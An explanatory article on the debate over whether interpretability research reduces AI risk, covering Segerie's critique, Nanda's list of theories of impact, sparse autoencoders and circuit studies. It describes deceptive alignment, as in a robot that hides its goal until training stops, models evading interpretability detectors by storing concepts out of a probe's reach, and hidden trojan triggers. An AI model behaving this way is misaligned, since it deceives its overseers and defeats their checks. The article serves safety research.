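# The skeptical case against interpretability's theories of impact, and the replies

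## What is interpretability, and how was it meant to reduce risk from AI?

Interpretability is research that explains a trained AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Many of its researchers hope to reduce existential risk from AI, the chance that AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that this hope was mostly misplaced, because nearly every proposed way for the research to reduce the risk was out of reach, duplicated something easier, or helped to make AI more powerful. Interpretability researchers have replied and new results have come in, but the debate is unresolved. It depends on a few technical ideas and on a list, written by one researcher in 2022, of ways interpretability might reduce the risk.

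### What researchers find inside a model

Engineers train neural networks, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead of writing their rules by hand as they do for ordinary software. In the usual procedure, as described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), people choose an objective, which scores how well the system does, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve the score. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The model's developers can look at every weight and still not know why the model gave one answer rather than another, because no weight corresponds to a rule that anyone wrote.

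Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations are the numbers the model computes from each input, layer by layer, on the way to its output. At a given layer, the activations for one word form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, or equivalently an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Each position in the list is, loosely, a neuron. Many neurons do not stand for a single concept, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field. The same neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars.

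Directions in the space of activations match concepts better than single neurons do. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic, and found a direction that is strongly active when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also active on Chinese, Greek and Russian sentences about the bridge, and on photographs of it, though the researchers had used only text to find the direction. Other San Francisco landmarks activate it weakly. This is an example of a feature, which is a property of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the model represents internally, often as a direction. To a first approximation, if *d* is an arrow of length one along the bridge direction and *x* is the arrow of activations, *d · x* measures how much "Golden Gate Bridge" there is in *x*.

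Why would a model use odd directions when it could give each concept its own neuron? The favoured answer is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Suppose the activations are a sum of features, *x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …*, where each *a* is the strength of one feature. Reading off feature *i* then gives

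*dᵢ · x = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)*, summed over every other feature *j*.

The sum on the right is interference. It is small because any one sentence touches on few topics, so almost all of the *a*'s are zero, and for the rest the products *dᵢ · dⱼ* are small. The model can therefore represent a great many concepts with only a little noise, some of which its later steps can remove. But every neuron now takes part in many features and has no single meaning, which makes the model harder for researchers to interpret.

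A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this mixture. It is a small second network that receives the activations *x* and rewrites them in terms of a very large dictionary of candidate features. For each candidate it computes a strength *fᵢ(x)*, which is zero or positive, and it then rebuilds the activations as *x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ*, where *b* is a constant. Its training minimises

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖*.

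The left-hand term penalises a bad copy, the other term penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million candidates, fewer than 300 were active on average for each word or word fragment. Researchers train an SAE without specifying which features it should find, then label a candidate by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. The bridge feature got its name this way.

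A probe works in the opposite direction, from the concept to the activations. To build one for the bridge, a researcher records the model's activations on texts about the bridge and texts about other things, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. Probes take little compute, but they detect only what somebody thought to label, and their success can depend on the choice of labels. Bereska and Gavves describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. One research group labelled the pieces "black" and "white" and could not read the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, the simplest kind. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the pieces "own" and "opponent's", and a linear probe then succeeded.

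Researchers can also change what a model does by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations or subtracting it from them. Templeton and colleagues did something close to this when they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Researchers can also use such interventions to test whether the model uses a direction. Its activity on texts about the bridge is only a correlation, but if strengthening it changes the output, that is evidence that later parts of the model use it.

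A feature is something a model represents, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation using features. Evan Hubinger (2019) gives a simple example in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Some image classifiers have one part that detects dogs facing left and another that detects dogs facing right, and a later part combines them into a dog detector. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that works upwards from such small pieces. Its most ambitious aim is to specify everything a network computes, perhaps as explicitly as a programmer's pseudocode. Olah thought this was possible, though he allowed that the result for a large model might be as long as the source code of an operating system.

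### Why good behaviour might not be enough

Interpretability would matter little for safety if developers could rely on testing their models and keeping the ones that behave well. Behavioural evaluation, which tests a model by its outputs alone, is the obvious way to find ordinary faults. Deceptive alignment is difficult to detect this way because the model behaves well when it judges that doing so serves different aims of its own.

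Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the idea, illustrate it with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Its designers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs, and it knows how its training works. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, the designers change its goal to A for all later runs. They make no corrections after the second run. A robot that goes straight to B reaches it only once, while one that goes to A twice keeps its goal and reaches B three times. A robot with goal B therefore does better by acting exactly like a robot with goal A until the corrections stop.

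An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis. Two visits to A are just as likely from the deceptive robot as from the honest one, so they don't change the odds between the two. More tests do not help if the model recognises them as tests. Hubinger and colleagues set demanding conditions for such deception to arise in a real system: the model must have an aim that persists as training changes its weights, some grasp of what training selects for, and an expectation that the pressure from training will eventually stop. They treated whether this is possible and whether it is likely as separate questions. The more general problem of trust already exists. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that developers cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and AISI's *How AI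 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent incidents in which they did not.

The two robots do differ inside. If someone could read the robot's aim from its activations, they would have evidence beyond its two visits to A. This is a large part of why interpretability appeals to people who worry about deception.

### Nanda's list

Finding the bridge feature does not by itself make anyone safer. A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps by which a line of research is supposed to reduce a risk, so that critics can ask whether each step would really happen. A long chain can be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely to. If five independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five hold about a third of the time.

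Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, gathered 19 existing theories in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022). Several were drawn from Hubinger's account of Olah. The list now has 20, the last credited to Tao Lin, and Segerie counts all 20. Nanda left them unsorted, but they fall fairly naturally into five groups. Some could belong to two. The numbers in brackets show how a small discussion group ranked the original 19 in an exercise Nanda ran.

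| Purpose | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| Checking models for misalignment | Auditing a model for deception (2); auditing a finished model in general (3); training AIs to interpret other AIs (9); auditing a training run (10) |
| Improving training | Checking alignment at each step of a recursive training scheme (5); intervening when problems appear during training (6); human feedback on a model's reasons as well as its answers (8); interpretability tools in the training objective (13); rewarding models whose behaviour has a short explanation (added later, unranked) |
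| Predicting and understanding AI | Speeding up other alignment research (1); evidence for or against feared failures (4); predicting future systems (7); forecasting sudden jumps (11); understanding as plainly useful (15) |
| Coordination, norms and regulation | An expectation that companies inspect models before release (12); two shifts in the culture of machine learning (14 and 16); better regulation (18); trust between rival developers (19) |
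| Extracting knowledge without deploying agents | "Microscope AI" (17) |

Auditing is the most intuitive of these theories of impact. Olah called it a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. A developer examines a trained model with interpretability tools before release. If the tools show, for example, that the model has learned to pursue a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, the developer discards it, trains another and releases only a model that passes. Hubinger added that this works well as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Nanda listed auditing for deception separately and thought it a much lower bar than a full audit, since partial knowledge of a model's features and circuits might be enough to reveal deception. Segerie considered auditing for deception the main motivation for interpretability in general. If either kind of audit finds a problem,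 the developer still has to know how to build a better model or persuade competitors not to release a similar one.

The boldest proposal for training is to put an interpretability tool into the objective itself. Researchers build a detector for some unwanted kind of thinking and add its reading to the model's score as a penalty, so that each adjustment of the weights pushes the reading down. If all goes well, the unwanted thinking disappears, but the reading can also fall while the thinking remains. A penalty on the bridge probe might produce a model that no longer thinks about the bridge, or one that stores the bridge along another direction that the probe doesn't detect. Nanda's entry allows for both outcomes. Its ambitious version assumes the tool is too good to game. The modest version accepts that a model could game the tool, but only with difficulty, so training would still favour honest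 models.

This was also the sharpest disagreement in the discussion group. Nanda preferred to keep the tools for auditing because a model gets no feedback about how its thoughts look from inside, so it can't learn to disguise them. Imagining himself watched by mind-reading aliens, he wrote, "I have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts." Others preferred to use the tools in training. They argued that a model that expected a scan might need very little deceptive thought during it, and that penalizing deception early in training might stop crude deceivers from developing into subtle ones.

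The theory about prediction is modelled on physics. Researchers find a mechanism in small models, learn when it forms and how it changes with size, and use the pattern to predict what larger models will do. Nanda's example was the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mr" comes up again, the induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". Induction heads form during a short stretch of training, which Nanda took to show that models may gain abilities suddenly. With many such findings, researchers might be able to warn developers about the next sudden gain before it happened.

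The fourth group of theories concerns how interpretability tools could influence people and institutions. If inspecting a model became cheap and reliable, customers and colleagues might come to expect it before any release. Regulators could then require it by law, because they would have a way to check compliance. The theories about culture are less precise. Olah gave the analogy of someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood and sees no particular reason to worry about a bigger one. After watching an engineer calculate the loads on a bridge, that person would notice when nobody had done the calculation.

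Microscope AI would avoid deploying dangerous AI systems altogether. Developers would train a model only to predict data, never let it act in the world, and study its internals so that people could use what it had learned. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, which provides users with translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language the system had learned. Olah agreed that this approach would probably lose out commercially to AI agents, and placed most of his hopes elsewhere.

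Nanda presented the list as provisional. He called the entries "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts", stressed that they were his own opinions and not Anthropic's, and said he had not thought hard about the categories and could cut the list down considerably. The rankings were off-the-cuff reactions that the participants should not be expected to defend. In one entry he asks whether the field needs a theory of impact at all, since it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding our black boxes would not help. He later said the list took one to three hours to write, but stood by its main point that interpretability could help in many ways. A critic who shows that an entry is weak has therefore not refuted a considered plan, and some entries never had a firm defender.

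### The field in mid-2023

By the summer of 2023 the research was well established in industry. Segerie named an established team at Anthropic and newer ones at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, a young AI safety organisation. Redwood Research and Conjecture, two other safety groups, had partly moved on to different work. Some researchers worked independently. Nanda had left Anthropic and was working alone and producing teaching materials when he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023) in February. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), from January 2025, lists him as a co-author at Google DeepMind.

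Results at the time were modest in scale. The best-known circuit in a language model was the one GPT-2 small, tiny by 2023 standards, uses to pick the right one of two names to finish a sentence. OpenAI had used a language model to write descriptions of individual neurons. Anthropic was working on dictionary methods for superposition, but it first demonstrated an SAE that autumn, after Segerie's critique, on a model with a single layer. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came the following spring.

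Even so, newcomers were entering the field quickly. At ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability, and Segerie reports that hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as those on other topics. *Impact stories for model internals* grew out of a workshop session that summer, inspired by Nanda's list, in which researchers excited about studying models from the inside, some of them new to the field, had to spell out exactly what they were aiming for and why.

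## What did the 2023 critique claim?

Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on 17 August 2023, partly to correct his own teaching. He admits in the post that when teaching newcomers to AI safety, he had steered too many of them towards interpretability. After he once gave a talk on the risks from AI and then a presentation on interpretability, someone asked him what the point of interpretability was, and he found the question awkward.

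He started by answering Nanda's list, then also criticized some ideas that he concedes nobody defends. He warned that he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers could dispute them one at a time without reading through qualifications. A counterexample to one of his sweeping claims may therefore not refute a more careful version, though it is still fair for defenders to answer the claim as he wrote it.

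He criticized interpretability for large deep-learning models like GPT. He did not object to methods for explaining small models, such as the short decision tree a bank might use to score loans. He granted that most mechanistic interpretability was not yet aimed at being useful, so he asked whether it could be useful in principle.

### Casper's engineering test

Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who posts as scasper, laid much of the groundwork in a series of twelve posts. The first, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023), appeared on 9 February 2023, and Segerie began his own inquiry by rereading the series. Casper complained that researchers had produced thousands of interpretability papers while engineers hardly used the resulting tools on real problems. He proposed judging a tool by whether it helps someone get something done, and holding it to the same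 standard as any simpler method for the same job.

Suppose a researcher generates an image that strongly activates one neuron of an image classifier, and the image looks like a dog. For Casper, it is still only a hypothesis that the neuron detects dogs. The hypothesis is stronger if photographs of dogs also activate the neuron, but as with the bridge feature, this is still only a correlation. The interpretation starts to count when the researcher removes the neuron and sees the predicted effect. More generally, Casper wanted interpretations that let people predict how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, edit the model to change what it does, or replace it with a simpler program. He looked up the four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and found that none tested its method adequately by his standard.

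On AXRP in May 2023, Casper discussed a benchmark of this kind that he had helped build. He and his colleagues planted twelve trojans, hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave, and measured how often nine interpretability tools helped people pick the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even the better tools averaged below 50 per cent. People did best when they saw the results of all nine together.

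Casper criticized mechanistic work more harshly, arguing that researchers picked flattering examples and studied small models on tasks that a person could have programmed by hand. He thought the hard part of explaining a network is guessing what its mechanism might be, which is easy on such tasks. Success on them is therefore, in his view, weak evidence that researchers could explain a model whose mechanism nobody knows in advance.

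Segerie repeated the point that no developer was publicly known to have used an interpretability technique in a leading commercial model such as ChatGPT. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion blocked forbidden pictures with a much cruder tool, which turned each picture into a list of numbers and rejected it if the list was too similar to those for certain taboo concepts. Segerie argued that if interpretability had offered something more convenient, developers would have used it. Their choice is weaker evidence against a young field that, as he says himself, was mostly not yet trying to be useful.

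He also went through papers that Casper had singled out as impressive and asked whether each could help against deceptive alignment. In one, researchers found the parts of an image generator that produced trees, switched them off, and saw the trees disappear from its pictures of churches. This method starts from something visible in the output, and a model that hides its aims by behaving well shows no visible sign of them there.

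But Casper wanted to improve interpretability research, while Segerie wanted fewer people to enter the field. Casper began from the premise that anyone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should care a lot about interpretability tools. He asked for better benchmarks, more automation and tools that work in combination, and he thought debugging inner mechanisms was the key to catching failures that stay hidden during testing. Segerie noted that some methods had become more rigorous since February, but he suspected that the whole approach might be fundamentally flawed.

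### The general objections

Segerie's broadest objection is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He thought this was especially true of work on deceptive alignment, and suspected that Redwood Research had stopped doing interpretability for this reason. The objection could hold even if interpretability works, since other methods might work better. The question remains open. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, asks whether researchers could detect deception or dangerous capabilities just as well by other means, and counts the lack of good evaluations among the field's most pressing problems.

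He also thinks that the field pursues too many goals at once. He borrows a maxim that advises donors to seek good feelings and good results through separate donations, because the gift that is best for one is rarely best for the other. By the same reasoning, someone who wants better regulation should work on regulation rather than hope for it as a by-product of studying neural networks. This advice is sound for a person with a single goal but less convincing as a criticism of a whole field, since one tool that does moderately well at five jobs can be a better use of resources than five specialised ones.

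His remaining major objection is that interpretability could do harm, mainly by helping developers build more capable systems. He considers two other disagreements less important. First, he thinks conceptual work is more urgent, because nobody has made clear what it would mean to check that a system is aligned, and interpretability is unlikely to answer that. Second, he thinks interpretability mostly explains phenomena that others have already found by observing models' behavior.

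Segerie spends much of the post trying to work out what finished interpretability would look like, such as a complete list of features, an annotated computer program, or a diagram of every circuit. He finds most of the answers unclear or out of reach. He is most confident in rejecting enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check each for danger.

He closes by writing that perhaps his main problem with interpretability is that it reinforces a story in which people must build powerful, dangerous AIs and then align them, whereas he would rather nobody built them.

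### Twenty theories and the charges against them

In an appendix, Segerie answers the entries of *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* one by one. He does not sort his replies, but most of them make one or more of four charges. A theory is infeasible if nobody knows how to carry it out or if it can't be done in time to matter. It is redundant if another method serves the same purpose better or with less effort. It is harmful if pursuing it would add to the danger, for example by making AI more capable. It is dependent if it works only when other theories on the list do. The numbers below give each entry's place on Nanda's list, not its rank in the discussion group.

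| Entry | Charges | Segerie's reply in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speeding up other alignment research | Dependent, harmful | Valid only if other theories succeed; would speed up capabilities research too |
| 2. Predicting future systems | Infeasible, redundant | Explains abilities that behavioural tests have already found; new research papers are a better guide |
| 3. Auditing a finished model | Infeasible, redundant | Auditors test what a model says; no visible way to audit GPT-4 from inside |
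| 4. Auditing for deception | Infeasible, redundant | Far beyond current methods; prompting and prevention look more workable |
| 5. Trust between rival developers | Redundant | Governance work and outreach to experts are more direct |
| 6. Evidence for or against feared failures | Infeasible, redundant | Probably too late by the time such evidence appears; other methods can also expose deception |
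| 7. Human feedback on a model's reasons | Redundant | Training models to reason step by step may work better; current research is about something else |
| 8. Checking alignment in a recursive training scheme | Infeasible | An improvement, but the check has no clear meaning and other problems would remain |
| 9. Interpretability tools in the training objective | Infeasible, harmful | Training against the tool selects for thoughts it cannot detect; especially open to misuse |
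| 10. Expectation of inspection before release | Redundant | Behavioural evaluations can already support it |
| 11. Better regulation | Redundant | Same reply as for entry 10 |
| 12. A culture that understands failures | Redundant | Outreach, standards and benchmarks are more direct |
| 13. A culture that notices its own ignorance | Redundant, harmful | Fascination with the research may draw people into building stronger models |
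| 14. Understanding as plainly useful | Harmful | Understanding has dangerous uses too, and money and people are scarce |
| 15. Microscope AI | Infeasible, redundant | New knowledge is too hard to read from weights; people learn from what models do |
| 16. Training AIs to interpret other AIs | Infeasible, harmful | Too speculative to rely on; AIs able to do it would already be dangerous |
| 17. Forecasting sudden jumps | Infeasible, redundant | Mostly the same reply as for entry 2 |
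| 18. Intervening during training | Infeasible, redundant | Mostly the same reply as for entry 4 |
| 19. Auditing a training run | Infeasible, redundant | Mostly the same reply as for entry 4 |
| 20. Rewarding behaviour with a short explanation | Infeasible, redundant, harmful | Same replies as for entries 9, 15 and 16 |

Segerie criticizes or qualifies every entry. He objects least to the first, which Nanda's discussion group had ranked highest, and accepts it on condition that other theories succeed.

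Redundancy is the most common charge, appearing in fifteen rows, and it is the only charge in five of them (5, 7, 10, 11 and 12). The case against those five depends entirely on how well the proposed substitute works. If models learned to recognise behavioural evaluations as tests, for instance, a regulator could no longer rely on those evaluations, and the theories about norms and regulation would become much more convincing.

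Segerie's answer to entry 8 partly falls outside the four charges. He agrees that the proposal would be an improvement but objects that it would leave other problems unsolved. He makes the same point about the whole field using the example of atomic bombs, which are dangerous even though people fully understand them. He also says that nobody ever claimed otherwise. His objection doesn't refute the proposal, because a method that removes part of a risk is still worth having.

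An audit could also work perfectly and change nothing. In a footnote, Segerie quotes two comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* that make this point. Charlie Steiner raised the problem of building a better model after a failed audit, and Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the problem of less careful competitors. Shah added that if the model passes, the developer could have skipped the audit. Segerie does not mention that Shah had qualified his comment in March 2023, five months before the critique. Shah had come to think he undersold auditing, because competitors may feel less need to race if they know that a developer audits its models deeply.

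### How the charges fit together

Segerie needs only one charge to hold to defeat a theory. Suppose a defender thinks that each of three independent charges has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The defender believes that each charge is probably wrong, yet the theory survives all three with a probability of only 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. This makes the critique robust, since answering one charge is not enough to defend a theory. For example, showing that interpretability can audit a model does not defend auditing if a few well-chosen prompts would have found the same fault.

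Interpretability needs only one of its 20 theories of impact to work, but the theories are not independent. Entries 4, 18 and 19 all require a way to recognise deception, or something close to it, from a model's internals, so they would probably fail together. Segerie can often answer one entry by pointing to his reply to another, which suggests that the list contains far fewer than 20 separate chances. Twenty independent theories with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one works, and the overlap makes that chance lower.

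Not every charge defeats a theory outright. Redundancy does so only if the cheaper method catches everything the other would catch, or if there is no money for both. Suppose a behavioural test misses one dangerous model in ten, and an internal probe misses half of them, independently of the test. A developer who uses both misses one in twenty, so adding the probe halves the number of dangerous models that get through, even though it is much the worse method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. Segerie's best response is that there are few researchers, so even a useful second method may not deserve their time.

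The charge of harm is harder to combine with the others, because it requires a method too weak to make AI safer to be strong enough to make it more dangerous. If interpretability's benefit to safety and the harm it does are both close to zero while it works poorly, and rise together as it improves, then any argument that it will stay weak is also an argument that it will stay harmless.

The claims are compatible if harm begins at a lower level of success than benefit does. Segerie argues that it does, because developers can clearly measure whether a model has become faster or more capable but have no such measure of safety. He says a partial insight is therefore easier to turn into better performance than into better oversight. At levels of success between the two thresholds, interpretability would do harm and little good. Whether this gap exists is an empirical question, and the answer may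 differ between techniques.

Some of the harms he describes would be just as likely if interpretability methods failed, and perhaps more likely. A misleading explanation can give developers false confidence, and a company can point to its safety research to make its other work look respectable.

Segerie's argument also poses a dilemma. If interpretability stays weak, the effort is wasted, and if it becomes powerful, people will misuse it. These claims are consistent, but powerful interpretability would bring large benefits as well as large harms, so the second claim counts against the research only if the harms exceed the benefits. Segerie accepts that someone has to make this comparison, but he asks the field's defenders to explain why the benefits outweigh the harms and does not estimate either himself. He cannot simply add the two charges together, because the more a reader believes that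 nobody will understand large models in time, the less that reader should fear that understanding them will lead to a breakthrough in capabilities.

### What Segerie spared

The "almost" in the title refers more to ideas outside Nanda's list than to any on it. Segerie's favorite theory was outreach, which meant using interpretability to interest people in AI safety and show them how little anyone understands these systems. He used interpretability this way in his own classes, and he thought the model that tracks an Othello board was good evidence to show people who believe that language models only parrot text. But he already had enough material for ten hours of teaching and saw no need for more. He also thought that most junior researchers who came to AI safety through interpretability would then do better to work on something else.

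Segerie also saw promise in trying to "retarget the search", which means finding the part of a system that represents its goal and replacing that goal with a better one, without having to explain the rest of the model. He pointed to work on a maze-solving network whose behaviour researchers could redirect by changing its activations. But he questioned whether this approach would address deception. Researchers can make a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on a sad prompt from its activations on a joyful one. If the model is deceptive in both cases, Segerie asks, would the result just be a joyful deceptive model?

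Relaxed adversarial training was the only end point that excited him at all. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. This is difficult when the dangerous input is something they can't fake, such as convincing evidence that humans have lost control. The relaxed version searches for dangerous internal states instead. In latent adversarial training, a concrete form of it, an adversary shifts the activations *h* by some amount *δ* of length at most *ε*, and training adjusts the weights *θ* to solve

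*min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ, θ)*,

where *L* measures how badly the model behaves. The formula also shows a limit that Segerie stressed. The model learns to behave well under small shifts, and deception might lie further away than *ε*. Developers would also have to choose *ε* and many other settings by trial and error, which is a bad way to proceed with a powerful model that may already be deceptive. As far as he knew, nobody had tested the exact procedure, and he thought that somebody probably should. Casper considered the technique neglected too and planned to work on it.

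Segerie wrote that there should probably be a "non-zero" number of interpretability researchers, called the work commendable and apologised for his adversarial tone. He was fairly sure that too many junior researchers had chosen the subject and less sure about senior ones, though he asked OpenAI and DeepMind for a written plan of what their teams expected to achieve. He wanted more people to work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, the technical side of AI governance, and public explanation of the risks. This recommendation is much more modest than the title, and someone could reject half the charges in the table and still agree that new graduates of training programmes would do more good in other areas.

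## Can a model be made safe by listing and understanding its parts?

Enumerative safety, the plan Segerie was most confident in rejecting, is attractive because it would come close to guaranteeing that a model is safe. If the list of the model's features is complete and every entry is harmless, the model should contain nothing dangerous. Segerie thought that nobody could complete such a list, and that even if somebody did, checking the entries would not show whether the model was safe.

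### A feature for guns

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie imagines a researcher who finds that channel 127 in layer 53 of a network responds to guns. The same feature could belong to a dangerous network or to one that is only good at recognising weapons, which the owner of a security camera would want. Segerie compares features to atoms, which by themselves reveal little about how dangerous a molecule will be. For example, chlorine gas is poisonous, but half the atoms in table salt are also chlorine.

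Some of the danger may lie outside the network. Segerie borrows the example of an AI that consults a recipe book and does whatever the book says. A researcher who inspected the AI's internals would find an ability to read and follow instructions, but what the AI does depends on the book.

The properties that worry people are also much broader than a single feature. Segerie names hacking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances). Situational awareness probably consists of knowing ordinary things, such as the date, the model's location and what its user currently needs. None of these would stand out as dangerous in a list of the model's features, and removing them would make the model a worse assistant.

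A system can also be deceptive without having a deceptive part. An AI sales assistant might have one component that predicts what a customer will believe and another that ranks possible replies by how likely they are to lead to a sale. Both are harmless alone, but together they will choose a misleading reply whenever that reply is the most likely to lead to a sale.

These examples all show that danger depends on how parts combine and what the model uses them for, so enumerative safety cannot guarantee that a model is safe. A list of features can still supply clues. If the gun feature became active while a model was answering a question about tomatoes, someone should look into it.

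Segerie's remaining objections are about the difficulty of listing the parts. In 2023 researchers had no agreed definition of a feature, although Olah and his colleagues had been writing about features for three years. Superposition made features harder to find. Because a feature can involve many neurons, a researcher has to consider neurons in sets rather than one at a time, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets. Researchers had already tried to label every neuron in vision models automatically. Most neurons were hard to describe simply, and Segerie saw no sign that the labels had changed how anyone makes vision systems safer.

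### What sparse autoencoders changed

SAEs largely dealt with the objection about search. Training finds a dictionary of useful directions automatically, so nobody has to go through the sets of neurons. Progress was fast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes an early success on a toy model with 512 neurons, in which one combination of neurons stood for God. The dictionary of 34 million candidates for Claude 3 Sonnet followed in 2024. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) also lists Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs covering many layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Segerie later reviewed his claims and wrote that the results had surprised him, since friends had tried the idea earlier without success.

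SAEs also turn up features that nobody was looking for, which may represent concepts that nobody would have thought to build a probe for. One feature found in Claude 3 Sonnet concerned sycophancy. Segerie replied that the model might use this feature only to recognise flattery in what it reads. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and a feature for lying is compatible with all three. His objection about the gun applies equally to features found by an SAE.

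A list also has to be complete if it is to give a guarantee, and these lists are not. The usual measure is the share of variance explained,

*1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)*,

where *x̂* is again the SAE's copy of the activations *x*, and *x̄* is their average. A perfect copy scores 1. Segerie puts the figure for the Claude dictionaries at 65 per cent and says that a model running on such copies would perform very poorly. The missing 35 per cent might not matter if it were noise, but he points out that models can do many things that no feature in the dictionary represents. An auditor has no entry to check for any of them. Researchers have since developed designs with names like BatchTopK and JumpReLU. According to *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, they change the tradeoff between a faithful copy and a short list of active features. Researchers still have to choose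 between the two.

An SAE's training texts also limit which features its dictionary contains. Segerie considers a model organism trained to misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. If researchers train an SAE on texts without the trigger, he expects the dictionary to contain no feature for the hidden behaviour. He suggested that someone test this prediction.

SAEs gave researchers a working definition of a feature as anything the dictionary contains. But the contents depend on how researchers set up the training. If they allow the wrong number of features to be active at once, an SAE can mix separate features together. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* cites Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) for a discussion of this problem. A larger dictionary also often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so that "dog" might become a dozen breeds. That is fine for exploring a model but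 awkward for anyone who wants a definitive inventory, because the number of parts depends on the size of the dictionary.

### Two attempts at reverse engineering

If danger comes from combinations, researchers need to know how a model's parts work together. Reverse engineering aims to explain this, but Segerie found it hard to say what a finished result would look like. It might be an explanation in everyday language, though it is unclear whether that should cover each word, sentence or paragraph the model writes. It might be a wiring diagram that reveals an ability to hack, but an ordinary test would reveal that too. Researchers nearly always start with prompts that already produce the behaviour they want to explain.

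He based much of his pessimism on two pieces of work. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. In a typical example, Mary and John visit a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model must name that person. It gives the right name, here Mary, a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. It could do this in three steps: find the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

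The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To test whether a head mattered, they replaced its output with the average of its outputs on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about who did what. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name.

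Some heads did not fit the three steps. A few push against the correct answer, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. Others, called backup heads, copy the right name only when the researchers have disabled the heads that normally do it. So if a developer removes the part responsible for some bad behaviour, another part may take over.

Wang and colleagues took their result as evidence that people can understand large models mechanistically, but they reported that the circuit failed their hardest tests. They also left out the layers between the attention heads, although disabling all of those layers except the first destroys the ability. Segerie thought the work was excellent but still found it discouraging. He estimated that someone would need a three-hour video to understand the circuit, which explains a single word. It explains why the model picks Mary over John, but not why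 those two names are the candidates.

The other example is *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study of a model with only two layers of eight attention heads each. Two of the heads in the upper layer looked like induction heads, the components in Nanda's "Mr Dursley" example. In causal scrubbing, researchers test an explanation of a component by replacing any information that the explanation implies is irrelevant with the corresponding values from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should be as good as before.

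An attention head matches a query, computed from the current word, against a key from each earlier word, and copies a value from the words that match best. According to the standard account, an induction head takes its queries and values directly from the words, and its keys from another head that looks one word back. Testing these claims separately recovered 51 per cent of the loss for queries, 90 per cent for values and 79 per cent for keys. Testing all three together recovered only 35 per cent. The researchers then revised the account four times.

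| Explanation tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every head in the lower layer | 62% |
| Adds the last three word fragments to queries and keys | 76% |
| Leaves four lower-layer heads as they are | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as if they looked only at the current word | 86% |

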